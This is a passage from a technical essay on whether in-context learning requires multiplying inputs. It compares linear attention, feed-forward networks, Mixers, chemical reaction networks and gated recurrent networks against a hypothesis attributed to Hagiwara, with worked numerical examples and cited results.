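Only the second term naturally has three factors. The first needs an extra 1 from the prompt, and the third needs an identity matrix. The scaled entries carry a factor of $\sqrt{\eta}$ because they always enter in pairs and each result must contain $\eta$ once. The prompt must therefore contain the constants and the scaled examples before the network runs. After the last update, one more layer multiplies $w$ by the query.

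The second construction uses extended linear self-attention (ELSA). Its prompt lists the inputs, the outputs, $\lambda$, $\sqrt{\eta}$, the query and $w$ in separate blocks, so the examples stay unscaled. Each update takes two ELSA layers with four heads each. In the first layer, three heads compute $X^\top X w$, $\lambda w$ and $-X^\top y$, and the fourth turns $\sqrt{\eta}$ into $-\eta$. In the second layer, one head multiplies $-\eta$ by the sum of the three terms, and the other three do nothing except give both layers the same structure.

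The gain is modest, since the prompt is easier to write but an update now takes eight heads instead of three. The layer of von Oswald and colleagues needs only a single head and the plain prompt matrix, because it changes the $y$ values instead of storing $w$. It performs least squares without the ridge penalty, though, so the comparison isn't quite fair. Still, much of the trouble with three factors comes from how Hagiwara organised the algorithm, and he acknowledges that ordinary linear attention might work with a different prompt or several layers per step.

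### Multiplying in the feed-forward layers instead

All these constructions use attention to multiply. Akyürek and colleagues perform the same kinds of regression but multiply outside attention. Hagiwara describes their design in two incompatible ways. He writes in his main text that GELU multiplies and layer normalisation divides, but in the closing remarks of his appendix, where he also lists his hypothesis, he names ReLU and batch normalisation instead.

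Akyürek and colleagues multiply with three GELU units, using a close relative of the four-unit formula, and discuss ReLU only as a cruder alternative. They divide with layer normalisation, which divides each row by that row's own standard deviation. If two entries in a row are $Nc$ and roughly $-Nc$, for some very large $N$, they determine the standard deviation almost alone. The other entries are then in effect divided by $c$ (or by $|c|$ if $c$ is negative) and by a known constant, which later weights can undo. Batch normalisation would not work here, because a trained network normally applies it with fixed averages from training, so it only scales and shifts by fixed amounts.

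Their gradient descent handles one example at a time, with $x$ and $y$ in separate tokens. For the example $(1, 2)$, the query 3, a starting value of $w = 0$, a step size of 0.5 and no penalty, the main operations are:

| Operation | Result | Part of the network |
|---|---|---|
| Copy $x$ into the token that holds $y$ | 1 | Attention |
| Compute $w^\top x$ | 0 | Weighted sum |
| Subtract $y$ | −2 | Weighted sum |
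| Multiply by $x$ | −2 | GELU |
| Update $w$ | 1 | Weighted sum |
| Copy the new $w$ to the next token | 1 | Attention |
| Multiply it by the query | 3 | GELU |

The second and last rows both contain a dot product of $w$ and an input. In the second row, $w$ is the initial value, which is the same for every prompt, so the network can store it as a weight and compute the dot product as a weighted sum. The updated $w$ in the last row depends on the example, so the network has to multiply inputs together.

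A second construction computes the ridge solution directly. It uses the Sherman–Morrison formula, which updates the inverse of a matrix when one more example arrives. For single-number inputs, if $a$ is the current inverse, the new one is

$$a - \frac{(ax)^2}{1 + a x^2}.$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the starting value is $a = 1$. The input 1 changes it to $1 - 1/2 = 1/2$, and the input 2 changes it to $1/2 - 1/3 = 1/6$, which equals $1/(1 + 1 + 4)$. Multiplying this by $\sum x_i y_i = 10$ gives 1.67 again. For longer inputs, the formula still divides only by a single number, so layer normalisation is enough.

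So regression needs products, but attention doesn't have to supply them. In both constructions, it only copies.

However, one gradient step for one example, written out in full, takes nine operations, each in its own layer, and the number of layers grows in proportion to the number of examples. A pass through 40 examples would take several hundred layers, whereas one layer of linear self-attention takes a gradient step for all 40 at once. The constructions of Akyürek and colleagues show that attention doesn't have to do the multiplying, but they leave open whether attention does it more efficiently.

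### Rules that are not linear

In the usual setup, linear attention cannot fit curved rules without feed-forward layers. Suppose the hidden rule is $y = x^2$, with the examples $(1, 1)$ and $(2, 4)$. One gradient step gives a prediction proportional to the query, so the prediction for 6 is twice the prediction for 3, when it should be four times as large.

Adding more attention layers doesn't help. *On the Role of Transformer Feed-Forward Layers in Nonlinear In-Context Learning* (Sun, Jadbabaie and Azizan, 2025) proves that a stack of linear attention layers of any depth has an expected error at least as large as that of the best linear rule for the same target. Two layers already compute products of up to nine prompt entries, but in the paper's networks, as in many others of this kind, tokens attend only to the examples. Each layer therefore multiplies the query's row by numbers that come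 from the examples alone, so the prediction remains a linear function of the query, however complicated those numbers are.

The missing products are those of the query with itself, and a gated feed-forward layer can compute them within the token. Sun and colleagues put a bilinear layer before the attention layer. In the example, it turns the inputs 1, 2 and 3 into their squares, 1, 4 and 9. The outputs 1 and 4 are linear in these new inputs, so attention can carry out ordinary linear regression:

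$$\eta\,(1 \cdot 1 + 4 \cdot 4) \cdot 9 = 9 \quad\text{for } \eta = \tfrac{1}{17}.$$

Each term now has five factors from the prompt: an example's $y$, its $x$ twice and the query twice. The feed-forward layer multiplies within each token, and attention multiplies across tokens.

For inputs with $d$ numbers, Sun and colleagues prove that one such block can learn random quadratic rules with an expected squared error that shrinks in proportion to $d^2/n$. Its rows must be wide enough to hold a constant, every input entry and every product of two entries, which is 231 numbers for $d = 20$. A narrower block can't hold all the products at once, but several blocks in sequence can each handle some of them. Using blocks in sequence also lets deep networks learn rules with higher powers.

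Von Oswald and colleagues had earlier made the same point for feed-forward networks in general. If such a network first transforms the inputs, a linear attention layer can do gradient descent on the transformed inputs. They tested this on sine waves with random height and phase, using ten points per prompt and a GELU network with 160 hidden units. After training, the network's predictions were very close to those of a control network whose attention weights they had fixed to perform one gradient step. Each $x$ here is a single number, so the feed-forward network only has to apply a nonlinear function to it, while attention computes the products between examples and query.

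### What trained networks do

Most of the constructions above have weights chosen by hand, which show what is possible but not what training finds.

The evidence is strongest for one layer of linear self-attention. Zhang and colleagues prove that an idealised form of training leads to the optimal weights, and von Oswald and colleagues found the same in practice. They trained such a layer on noiseless prompts with ten examples of ten numbers each, and its error matched that of one gradient step with the best step size. After a simple rescaling, the trained weights also resembled the constructed ones, and averaging the two sets gave a network that worked equally well. On inputs larger than those in training, the layer and the gradient step went wrong in the same way. These results strongly suggest that the layer performs the same calculation as the gradient step.

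Deeper networks do better than plain gradient descent. A trained network with five linear attention layers had a lower error than five gradient steps, but its predictions closely matched a variant that von Oswald and colleagues call GD++. Besides changing the $y$ values, GD++ changes the inputs at each step. If the examples' inputs are the columns of $X$, it multiplies each input by

$$I - \gamma XX^\top,$$

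where $\gamma$ is a small number fixed in training. This shrinks the directions in which the inputs vary most, so that later steps make more even progress. The correction itself is a product of three inputs. For the five-layer network, the match is in behaviour only, because averaging its weights with the constructed ones, after the same simple rescaling, made it worse.

With softmax attention and layer normalisation, the networks still learned well but matched gradient descent less closely. Softmax was useful when $x$ and $y$ were in separate tokens. In that setting, a network with two attention layers matched only one gradient step, and the first layer seemed to be used for copying each $y$ next to its $x$. The team could not get this network to train with linear attention in the first layer.

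Akyürek and colleagues trained complete transformers, with softmax attention and GELU layers, on prompts with 40 examples of eight numbers each. The algorithm that best matched the predictions changed with depth:

| Layers | Closest algorithm |
|---|---|
| 1 | One gradient step, but the match is poor |
| 2 to 4 | Ridge regression |
| 8 or more | Least squares |

The poor match for one layer does not contradict the near-perfect match that von Oswald and colleagues reported. Here $x$ and $y$ are in separate tokens, and a single layer cannot combine them before comparing the examples with the query.

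The best model had 16 layers. On noiseless prompts, the squared difference between its predictions and those of least squares was less than 0.01 for almost any number of examples. When the training data contained noise, the transformers' predictions were closest to those of ridge regression with the best possible $\lambda$. Sixteen layers are far too few for the paper's example-by-example construction, so the trained model must compute its predictions in some other way.

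They trained a probe, a small second network, to read particular quantities from the transformer's intermediate results. In a task with four numbers per input, the probe could recover $X^\top y$ from around layer 7 and the least-squares solution from around layer 12. This order is expected, since the solution depends on $X^\top y$. A probe with a hidden layer can do some multiplying itself, which weakens the evidence. But the same kind of probe did much worse on a transformer trained with one fixed rule, which didn't have to learn from the prompt. The products of $x$ and $y$ therefore seem to be present in the model that does have to learn from the prompt. Attention and the GELU layers can both compute these products, and it is unknown which did.

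All of these networks are small and saw nothing but regression in training, so they cannot settle whether large language models do gradient descent.

### Tasks that need no products

Regression may also be an unusually demanding case. Suppose a prompt contains three noisy measurements of the same unknown quantity, 4, 6 and 5, and the network must predict the next one. The unknown quantity changes with every prompt, so the network must learn it from the examples. The obvious prediction is their average, 5, which is a weighted sum with each weight fixed at $1/3$. This is in-context learning by the usual definition, but it doesn't require multiplying inputs together.

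To translate "chien" after two examples, a model has to combine the examples with the query, because the same word needs a different answer if the examples show plurals. If the examples only have to select one of a few tasks the model learned in training, switches that are either 0 or 1 can represent the selection, and two ReLUs can multiply a bounded number by such a switch exactly. The network needs products of two numbers that can both take any value only when the examples specify a rule with continuously varying coefficients, as in regression.

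## How well networks without products of inputs learn in context

Linear regression requires products of inputs, so a feed-forward network that learns a linear rule from its prompt has to approximate them with ordinary units. If the prompt has 40 examples and each $x$ has 20 entries, multiplying each example's $y$ by every entry of its $x$ takes 800 products, or 3,200 GELU units at four per product.

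The earlier figure of 12 weights per product counted only the weights that do any work. A standard feed-forward layer has a weight for every pair of an input and a hidden unit, and training has to discover which ones should be zero. The prompt matrix has 41 rows of 21 entries, or 861 numbers, so the 3,200 units come with 2,755,200 weights. Twice as many examples mean about twice as many inputs and twice as many units, and therefore roughly four times as many weights:

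| Examples | Hidden units | Weights into the hidden layer | Weights in a linear attention layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 3,200 | 2,755,200 | 1,323 |
| 80 | 6,400 | 10,886,400 | 1,323 |
| 160 | 12,800 | 43,276,800 | 1,323 |

The attention layer has three weight matrices with $21 \cdot 21 = 441$ entries each, whatever the length of the prompt. It also does less arithmetic: about 90,000 multiplications for 40 examples, and about twice that for 80. (The feed-forward network still has to add up its products and multiply the sums by the query, but this takes only 20 further products.)

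These figures are for one way of building the network. Computing each product with three units, as Akyürek and colleagues do, would save a quarter of the units, and a more efficient design might save more.

### A task with a proved gap

No design can save much on a task called sparse averaging. *Representational Strengths and Limitations of Transformers* (Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky, 2023) defines the task for a prompt of $N$ tokens. Each token holds its own position, a list $z$ of $d'$ numbers whose squares add up to at most 1, and the positions of $q$ tokens, which can change from prompt to prompt. For each token, the network has to output the average of the $z$ lists at the $q$ positions it names. For example, if four tokens hold the numbers 0.2, 0.6, −0.4 and 0.8, and the first token names positions 2 and 4, its output should be 0.7.

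A network whose first layer takes weighted sums of the whole prompt needs at least $Nd'/2$ units in that layer if $q$ is at most $N/2$ and its output must be within $1/(2q)$ of the right answer on every prompt. For $N = 1{,}000$ tokens with $d' = 20$ numbers each, the minimum is 10,000 units. With $q = 3$ positions per token, the layer has 24,000 inputs and so at least 240 million weights.

If the first layer has fewer units, some nonzero choice of the $z$ lists contributes zero to every weighted sum in that layer. The network therefore gives the same output when all the signs in those lists are reversed. But at least one token has a nonzero list, and when both prompts name that token, their correct averages differ by $2/q$, so the network is off by at least $1/q$ on one of them.

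The first layer would have to be just as wide even if the later layers could multiply inputs exactly or contained attention, so the bound cannot be due to missing products. The first layer takes the same weighted sums whichever tokens the prompt refers to, so it has to pass on at least about half of the numbers in the prompt.

A single softmax attention head needs only on the order of $d' + q\log N$ numbers per token. Each token's query gets a high score with the keys at the $q$ named positions, and the softmax gives each a weight close to $1/q$. Going from a thousand tokens to a million doubles $\log N$, while the minimum width of the fully connected layer grows a thousandfold. The result assumes that a feed-forward network can first turn each token's positions into suitable keys and queries, if necessary with a lookup table. Sanford and colleagues do not count the size of that network.

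They also trained small networks on the task, with 20 tokens, four numbers per token and three positions to average. Only attention did well on new prompts. The feed-forward network had 256 hidden units, far more than the 40 the theorem requires, so the bound doesn't explain its failure. It more likely failed because it had only 1,000 training prompts.

Data is the subject of a second theorem. Mousavi-Hosseini, Sanford and colleagues (2025), in *When Do Transformers Outperform Feedforward and Recurrent Networks?*, consider prompts that name just one of $N$ tokens. The answer is a weighted sum of that token's $d$ numbers, with the same hidden coefficients in every prompt. After training on $n$ prompts, a network with a fully connected first layer has an error of at least

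$$1 - \frac{n}{Nd}$$

on the scale where always answering zero gives 1. With 100 tokens of ten numbers each, 500 training prompts leave an error of at least 0.5, even if the network is infinitely wide. A one-layer transformer needs a number of training prompts that hardly depends on $N$.

Roughly speaking, the fully connected layer has to learn the same ten coefficients a hundred times, because it has separate weights for every position and what it learns at position 3 doesn't help at position 70. The theorem assumes normally distributed inputs, the least favourable coefficients, and training that keeps the weights small. Like the bound on width, it allows any kind of layer after the first, including attention.

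### Regression with feed-forward networks

A plain feed-forward network can learn in context if the prompt is short and training data are plentiful. Tong and Pehlevan trained such networks on linear regression. Each prompt had eight examples of eight numbers each, a new rule, and noise of variance 0.05. The networks took the whole prompt matrix as input, flattened into one row of 81 numbers, and had two to eight hidden layers with 128 to 2,048 ReLUs each.

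Tong and Pehlevan compared these networks with transformers at equal compute, measured by the total number of arithmetic operations in training. A training step of a small feed-forward network uses few operations, so the network can take more steps within the same total. The longest feed-forward runs had 2,048,000 steps with 128 fresh prompts each, about 262 million prompts in all. For transformers, the maximum was 77 million. The comparison is therefore fair in computation but not in data, and the theorem on training prompts suggests that the need for data is a feed-forward network's greatest weakness. Tong and Pehlevan acknowledge that unlimited data favours feed-forward networks and expect transformers to do better when data are scarce.

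The transformers had somewhat lower error when given little computation. With enough computation, both kinds of network came close to the error of ridge regression with the best penalty, which is the lowest error possible on this task.

This is much better than one gradient step. At this noise level, the formula of Mahankali and colleagues gives an error of 0.54 for a single step of the best size, on the scale where always answering zero gives 1. Ridge regression gives an error of roughly 0.2. To get near that value, these networks have to approximate both the products and the division in the ridge formula, or do something equivalent, using only weighted sums and ReLUs.

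The networks did not memorise the rules, since every prompt had a new one. In a separate test, Tong and Pehlevan drew the rules from a fixed pool. With a small pool, all the networks memorised its rules and did badly on others. As the pool grew, they switched to working out the rule from the examples. The transformers switched at a somewhat smaller pool size, so they needed less variety in training.

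The plain feed-forward network's error rose quickly with the number of examples in the prompt, and beyond 26 examples the network did no better than one that always outputs zero. The transformers generally performed near the optimum, though less reliably on long prompts.

The network probably wasn't too small. Four ReLUs cannot multiply two numbers accurately, but they can compute

$$|x+y| - |x-y|,$$

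which is twice the smaller of the two sizes, with the sign of the product. Even this crude substitute, used in place of the true products and scaled properly, would predict better than always answering zero. For 27 examples of eight numbers, it takes $27 \cdot 8 \cdot 4 = 864$ units in the first layer and a few more in the second. The wider networks had room for that, so for them at least, training must have failed to find weights that exist.

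### Mixers

Tong and Pehlevan tested a third kind of network on the same task, the MLP-Mixer, which other researchers had introduced in 2021 for recognising images. It keeps the prompt as a matrix and mixes it in two directions. Leaving out the constants, one layer of their version computes

$$\sigma(Z X W).$$

The weight matrix $W$ combines the entries within each row, and the weight matrix $Z$ combines the rows by fixed mixing.

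The Mixers also came close to matching ridge regression, and unlike the plain feed-forward network, they still did with long prompts. Their error was even steadier than the transformers'.

Many networks called Mixers would provide little evidence about Hagiwara's hypothesis, because they contain layer normalisation or gates, which divide or multiply by numbers computed from the input. The original Mixer has layer normalisation and skip connections. Tong and Pehlevan left out both because the simpler version worked well enough. Their Mixer also has no gates, and its elementwise function is ReLU.

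This network consists only of the two older parts in Hagiwara's remark, weighted sums and an elementwise layer. Like every ReLU network, it cannot multiply two varying inputs exactly, even on a limited range. Yet it learns linear rules from examples about as well as any method can, although this was the task that most seemed to need multiplication of inputs. The strong form of the hypothesis, that in-context learning requires an operation that multiplies inputs, is therefore false.

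Neither the Mixer nor the plain feed-forward network has a built-in way to multiply inputs, yet only the Mixer copes with long prompts, so built-in multiplication can't explain the difference. A more plausible explanation is that the Mixer applies the same $W$ to every row, so once it has learned to multiply $x$ by $y$ for one example, it can do so for all of them. To multiply each example's $y$ by the 20 entries of its $x$, it needs 80 GELU units per row, which share $21 \cdot 80 = 1{,}680$ weights. The matrix $Z$ for 40 examples and a query adds another $41 \cdot 41 = 1{,}681$, for a total of 3,361 weights. The fully connected layer needs 2.75 million for the same products. With ReLU, accurate products take more units in both designs.

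However, the Mixer shares weights in only one direction, while attention shares them in both. $Z$ has separate weights for every row, so it grows to 6,561 weights with 80 examples, and a Mixer trained with 40 examples in context has no weights for a forty-first.

Tong and Pehlevan also tried a version of the task that required a prediction after every example. They filled the unused part of the prompt matrix with zeros so that the feed-forward networks and Mixers could accept any length up to a maximum. The results were similar. All three architectures reached near-optimal errors when given a lot of compute, and only the plain feed-forward network had trouble with long prompts.

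### Classification and comparison

In Tong and Pehlevan's classification task, the inputs form 2,048 clusters, each with one of 32 labels. The prompt contains eight labeled points followed by a query from the same cluster as some of them, and the network has to output the query's label. To check that the network gets the label from the prompt, they tested it on new clusters and on old clusters with swapped labels.

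All three kinds of network solved the task almost perfectly with enough computation, and the plain feed-forward network did slightly better than the others with little computation. Longer prompts did not reduce its accuracy on this task, though the Mixers got a little worse. But when the clusters were new in every training prompt and prompts had 16 or more examples, none of the networks, including the transformers, learned to do better than guess between the labels in the prompt.

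This result is weaker evidence against the hypothesis than regression is, because the task is easier to do without multiplying inputs. A network can check whether the query $u$ matches an example $x$ by computing $|u_j - x_j|$ with two ReLUs per entry. The check produces a switch close to 0 or 1, and a ReLU network can easily multiply a label by such a switch.

Liu, Tan and colleagues (2025) prove in *In-Context Learning as Nonparametric Conditional Probability Estimation* that, under suitable assumptions, a feed-forward network's error on classification shrinks with the number of training tasks as fast as any method's could, apart from logarithmic factors. They prove the same for transformers. But both results hold for a fixed number of examples in the prompt, and two networks can improve at the same rate even if one always needs far more data. The theorem therefore supports the finding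 for short prompts but leaves the question of prompt length open.

Tong and Pehlevan added three tasks from psychology that require comparing points in the plane. For these tasks, they included a fourth kind of network, which receives only dot products between the points and so has products of inputs built in.

| Task | Feed-forward network against transformer | Network that sees only dot products |
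|---|---|---|
| Which of five points on a circle is closest to the query? | Much better | Best of all |
| Which of six points lies away from the cluster? | Much better | Best of all |
| Which of six points lies off the line? | Slightly better | Fails, unless it has two extra layers |

"Better" means a lower error for the same amount of training computation. The feed-forward network also still found the closest point when the circle was larger or smaller than in training, while the transformer's accuracy fell quickly. Like all the other networks, it failed on points in random order after training on points in clockwise order.

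Built-in products made learning easier in the first two tasks, where a dot product is close to the answer. In the third task, they made learning harder until there were further layers to process them. These results fit a weaker version of Hagiwara's idea, that products of inputs help with tasks that depend mostly on such products.

Boix-Adsera and colleagues had earlier proved that feed-forward networks cannot learn to recognise whether two symbols are the same if the symbols did not occur in training, which seemed to rule out this kind of success. Tong and Pehlevan attribute this result to the encoding used in the proof, which gives each symbol one input for the first position and another for the second. If neither A nor B occurred in training, the network has learned nothing that connects A in the first position with A in the second, so it cannot tell AA from AB.

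Language models instead look up each symbol's list of numbers in one table shared by all positions. With such a table, a feed-forward network learned the task. Trained on half of a set of symbols and tested on the other half, it did clearly better than chance once there were about 500 symbols, and was almost always right beyond about 4,000. As with the Mixer, the network succeeded because it shared weights between positions, and it had no built-in multiplication.

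### Matching in a chemical network

Something similar to in-context learning is possible outside neural networks. *In-context learning emerges in chemical reaction networks without attention* (Floyd, Lopez Rios and colleagues, 2026) simulates mixtures of chemical species that turn into one another. The prompt consists of several items, each a list of numbers, and a query that is a copy of one of them. Each reaction has rate $e^{K^\top z}$, where $z$ is the whole prompt written as one list and $K$ is a list of trained weights. The mixture settles into a steady state, and weighted sums of the final concentrations indicate which item matches the query.

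In the standard setting, with five species and four items of four numbers each, accuracy on items from new classes was close to 100%, compared with 25% for guessing.

The mechanism is easiest to see in the smallest case, although the smallest case does not work. Take two species, A and B, and two items $z_1$ and $z_2$ that are single numbers, with the query $u$. In the steady state, the share of A is

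$$\frac{e^{a}}{e^{a} + e^{b}},$$

where $a$ and $b$ are weighted sums of the prompt. This is a softmax of two scores, except that each score is a weighted sum and not a product of a query and a key. Floyd and colleagues derive the weights

$$a = z_1 - 2z_2 + u, \qquad b = -2z_1 + z_2 + u,$$

up to scaling. If A dominates, the answer is item 1, and if B dominates, it is item 2.

| $z_1$ | $z_2$ | $u$ | $a$ | $b$ | Answer | Correct? |
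|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 | −2 | Item 1 | Yes |
| 1 | 3 | 3 | −2 | 4 | Item 2 | Yes |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | −4 | 2 | Item 2 | No |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | −4 | Item 1 | No |

With these weights, $a - b = 3(z_1 - z_2)$, so the network picks the larger item whatever the query is, and it is right only when the query matches that item. Other weights don't help, because reversing the sign of every number in the prompt reverses the sign of $a - b$, which changes the answer but not which item matches the query. With two species, the network can therefore be right only half the time, as the simulations of Floyd and colleagues also found.

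Adding a third species solves the problem. The share of each species is then a sum of three exponentials divided by the sum of all nine, and the exponentials are computed from six trained lists of weights. One exponential can dominate when the query matches a larger item 1, another when it matches a smaller item 1, and likewise for item 2. Floyd and colleagues call this subspace projection. All prompts in which a given item equals the query lie in one flat subspace, and training sets the weights so that which weighted sum is largest depends on which subspace the prompt is in. The mixture can therefore identify the matching item without comparing the query with one item at a time.

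The number of items is limited in two ways. It can't be much larger than the number of species, because each possible answer needs a recognisable pattern of concentrations. And for $N$ items of $D$ numbers, covering both halves of every subspace takes about

$$2N(N+1)D$$

trained weights. Four items of four numbers need 160, and a fully connected mixture of five species has 400. Eight items need 576, so here too, doubling the length of the prompt multiplies the cost by almost four. For two species and two single-number items the formula gives 12, and only six are available. The estimate also predicted fairly well how many weights Floyd and colleagues could remove from larger networks before the accuracy dropped, though some mixtures in which species compete for a resource managed with fewer.

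The trained three-species network failed when the numbers in the prompt were larger than those in training, but a version with weights worked out by hand did not. All of these results come from simulations, and Floyd and colleagues only outline how a laboratory might build such a system.

This result shows clearly that matching a query to an item doesn't require a separate score for every pair. It is weak evidence about whether in-context learning needs multiplication, because the mixture itself multiplies quantities computed from the prompt, much as networks with logarithms and exponentials do. A reaction's speed is its rate times a concentration, and both depend on the prompt. With three species, each of the nine exponentials is a product of two reaction rates. The task is also a limited form of in-context learning, since the labels never enter the mixture, which only has to identify an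 item. The ungated Mixer remains a better counterexample to the claim that in-context learning requires multiplying inputs.

### From small tasks to language

A defender of attention can object that all these tasks are small. The regression prompts contain a few dozen numbers, most experiments fix the number of examples in advance, and each network is trained on only one task. Tong and Pehlevan acknowledge that it is unclear how feed-forward designs compare with transformers on complex tasks at scale. They cite other researchers' good results with such designs on language and images, but those results do not measure in-context learning specifically.

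The required size alone makes the reply convincing for the plain feed-forward network. The largest GPT-3 accepts 2,048 tokens and represents each by 12,288 numbers, about 25 million numbers in all. A fully connected layer that could retrieve any token's numbers, as in sparse averaging, would need at least half as many units as there are input numbers, and more than 300 trillion weights, compared with 175 billion in all of GPT-3.

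A Mixer would need far fewer weights. Its matrix $Z$ for 2,048 tokens has about four million weights per layer, which is small for a language model. But it mixes tokens the same way for every prompt, which is a problem for text. The example in row 5 of a regression prompt always plays the same part, whereas the word that matters in a text may be three tokens back or three hundred, and the Mixer needs separate weights for each possibility.

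Experiments in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) are consistent with this. In one task, the network sees 16 random bits and has to predict 16 more, each of which depends on three of the first 16. The three positions stay the same throughout training, so fixed mixing is ideal, and a Mixer learned them about ten times faster than a transformer. Because the rule never changes, this isn't in-context learning. Baherwani and colleagues report the advantage only for this task, and not for their other artificial task, cellular automata, in which a network may have to work out from earlier rows of cells which of several rules applies.

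Given these results, Hagiwara's suggestion can hold only in a weaker form, as a claim about compute and prompt length. A Mixer closes most of the gap in compute without multiplying inputs, so attention's clearest advantages over it are in handling prompt length and in adapting its mixing to the prompt.

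## Networks that multiply inputs without attention

The ungated Mixer learned from examples although it had no built-in way to multiply inputs. Pre-transformer networks that could multiply inputs provide the opposite test of Hagiwara's argument. If multiplying inputs is what makes in-context learning work, these networks should have been good at it. Premise 3 implies that no such networks existed.

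Hagiwara names two earlier designs, convolutional and residual networks, and the premise is true of both in their plain form. But other networks also existed before 2017, and these two were not the usual choice for text.

### Products before the transformer

In 1986 David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and James McClelland described the sigma-pi unit, which multiplies inputs first and then takes a weighted sum of the products:

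$$\sum_j w_j \prod_{i \in S_j} x_i.$$

Each $S_j$ is a fixed group of inputs. If the groups are $\{1,3\}$ and $\{2,4\}$ and both weights are 1, the unit returns $x_1x_3 + x_2x_4$, the dot product of $(x_1, x_2)$ and $(x_3, x_4)$. A layer of sigma-pi units can therefore multiply two input matrices exactly. But it needs a separate weight for every product, so it must grow with the number of examples.

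In a fast-weight network, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 1991, one network writes the matrix that another network uses. For each token, the first network computes two lists of numbers, $v_t$ and $k_t$, and adds their products to the matrix:

$$W_t = W_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top.$$

The second network multiplies $W_t$ by a further list computed from the input. (Despite the name, the entries of $W_t$ are not weights in the sense used here.)

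The long short-term memory network, or LSTM, dates from 1997 and was a standard design for text until transformers replaced it. It is a recurrent network, which reads the prompt one token at a time and carries a list of numbers, its state, from each token to the next. In its modern form, the main formulas are

$$c_t = f_t \odot c_{t-1} + i_t \odot g_t, \qquad h_t = o_t \odot \tanh(c_t).$$

The list $c_t$ is the memory, $g_t$ is new content and $h_t$ is the output. The gates $f_t$, $i_t$ and $o_t$ contain numbers between 0 and 1 that determine how much to keep, write and output, respectively. The forget gate $f_t$ was added later, in 1999. The network computes all three gates and $g_t$ from the current token and the previous output, so the term $i_t \odot g_t$ is a product of two quantities that both depend on the prompt.

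Even attention is older than the transformer. Dzmitry Bahdanau and colleagues added it to a recurrent translation network in 2014, and the transformer, introduced in 2017, uses attention without recurrence. Premise 3 is therefore false of neural networks in general.

### Gates and matrix products

One could defend the premise by insisting on matrices. An LSTM gate multiplies two lists entry by entry, which is not matrix multiplication. For $a = (1, 2)$ and $b = (3, 4)$, the two operations give

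$$a \odot b = (3, 8), \qquad a\,b^\top = \begin{bmatrix} 3 & 4 \\ 6 & 8 \end{bmatrix}.$$

The gate pairs each number with one partner, while the matrix product contains every pairing. But a gate can produce all four products if weighted sums first copy the numbers:

$$(1, 1, 2, 2) \odot (3, 4, 3, 4) = (3, 4, 6, 8).$$

Further weighted sums can then add up the products, so gates can build any matrix product. But multiplying two lists of $n$ numbers this way takes $n^2$ entries.

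The defence fails anyway for fast-weight networks, since $v_t k_t^\top$ is a matrix product. Reading the accumulated matrix with a query $q$ gives

$$W_t\, q = (v_1k_1^\top + \dots + v_tk_t^\top)\,q = \sum_{i=1}^{t} v_i\,(k_i^\top q),$$

which is linear self-attention over the tokens so far. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) made this equivalence the title of a paper, *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers*.

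The earlier regression problem had the examples $(1, 2)$ and $(2, 4)$, the query 3 and a step size of 0.2. Here the keys are the inputs, 1 and 2, and the values are the outputs times the step size, 0.4 and 0.8. The state starts at 0, rises to $0.4 \cdot 1 = 0.4$ after the first example, and then to $0.4 + 0.8 \cdot 2 = 2$ after the second. Multiplying it by the query gives 6, as before. The state now encodes the rule "multiply by 2", so the network no longer needs the examples.

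Adding up products has a drawback. If the same two examples appear again, the state rises to 4 and the prediction to 12. *Going Beyond Linear Transformers with Recurrent Fast Weight Programmers* (2021) describes a variant, the Delta Net, that takes the existing state into account before changing it. With a step size $\beta$, its update is

$$W_t = W_{t-1} + \beta\,(v_t - W_{t-1}k_t)\,k_t^\top.$$

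It stores only the part of $v_t$ that the state doesn't already return for $k_t$. With $y$ as the value and $\beta = 0.2$, the state is 1.68 after the two examples and 1.95 after a second pass through them, so it approaches 2 instead of overshooting. This is gradient descent on one example at a time, the method that Akyürek and colleagues built from many feed-forward layers.

### Gated networks that learn attention

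Gates alone are enough for linear self-attention, as Zucchet, Kobayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Gated recurrent neural networks discover attention*, proved with a simplified recurrent network:

$$h_{t+1} = \lambda \odot h_t + g^{\text{in}}(x_t), \qquad y_t = D\,g^{\text{out}}(h_t).$$

Here $\lambda$ is a list of weights, $D$ is a weight matrix, and each $g$ multiplies two weighted sums entry by entry, like a bilinear layer. In their construction, the first gate multiplies every entry of $v_t$ by every entry of $k_t$. State entries with $\lambda = 1$ add up these products over the whole prompt, and entries with $\lambda = 0$ hold only the current query. The second gate multiplies the sums by the query, and $D$ adds up the results.

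For tokens of $d$ numbers, this takes $d^2 + d$ state entries, or $d(d+1)/2 + d$ with a more compact arrangement. To test whether training would produce this construction, Zucchet and colleagues trained a network with 100 state entries to imitate a linear attention layer with random weights and $d = 4$. They could then delete 86 entries without changing the network's function, leaving 14, the same number as in the compact arrangement. They also wrote out the trained network and the attention layer as polynomials and found nearly the same coefficients, so the two should agree even far outside the range of the training data.

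The same kind of network, trained on in-context regression with 12 examples, learned to take one step of gradient descent. Its loss was 0.0945. The best single step, which is also the optimum for one layer of linear attention, has a loss of 0.0947.

The network needs many more weights than attention, because the number grows as $d^4$. With rows of 21 entries, as in the larger regression prompts, $d^4$ is about 194,000, while linear attention needs 1,323 weights. But the network uses the same weights for every token, so it doesn't have to grow with prompt length.

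One of their comparisons comes close to a fair test of Hagiwara's argument. In a related recurrent design, they replaced the gates with small feed-forward networks with the same number of weights. The network could still pass information from token to token through its state, but it no longer had built-in multiplication. It became much worse at imitating attention and at learning regression in context. This is good evidence that built-in products help a network of a given size.

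However, the best learner in their regression comparison was the GRU, a simplified relative of the LSTM, introduced in 2014. Zucchet and colleagues show that GRUs cannot implement linear attention, however many layers they have, because they have no mechanism for multiplying keys by values. A single LSTM layer can in principle do so, at least approximately, but training did not find weights that do this. With enough weights, the GRU still did better than a single gradient step, so it must use some other method, and a network can evidently learn well from examples without being able to reproduce attention's products.

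### Conflicting results for LSTMs

Before the transformer, some networks could already learn new tasks from a few examples without changing their weights. Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, point to several papers from 2016 that showed this. Hochreiter and two colleagues had trained LSTMs to do it with quadratic functions in 2001. These researchers had designed the training to produce the ability. GPT-3 seemed new because the ability appeared without such training.

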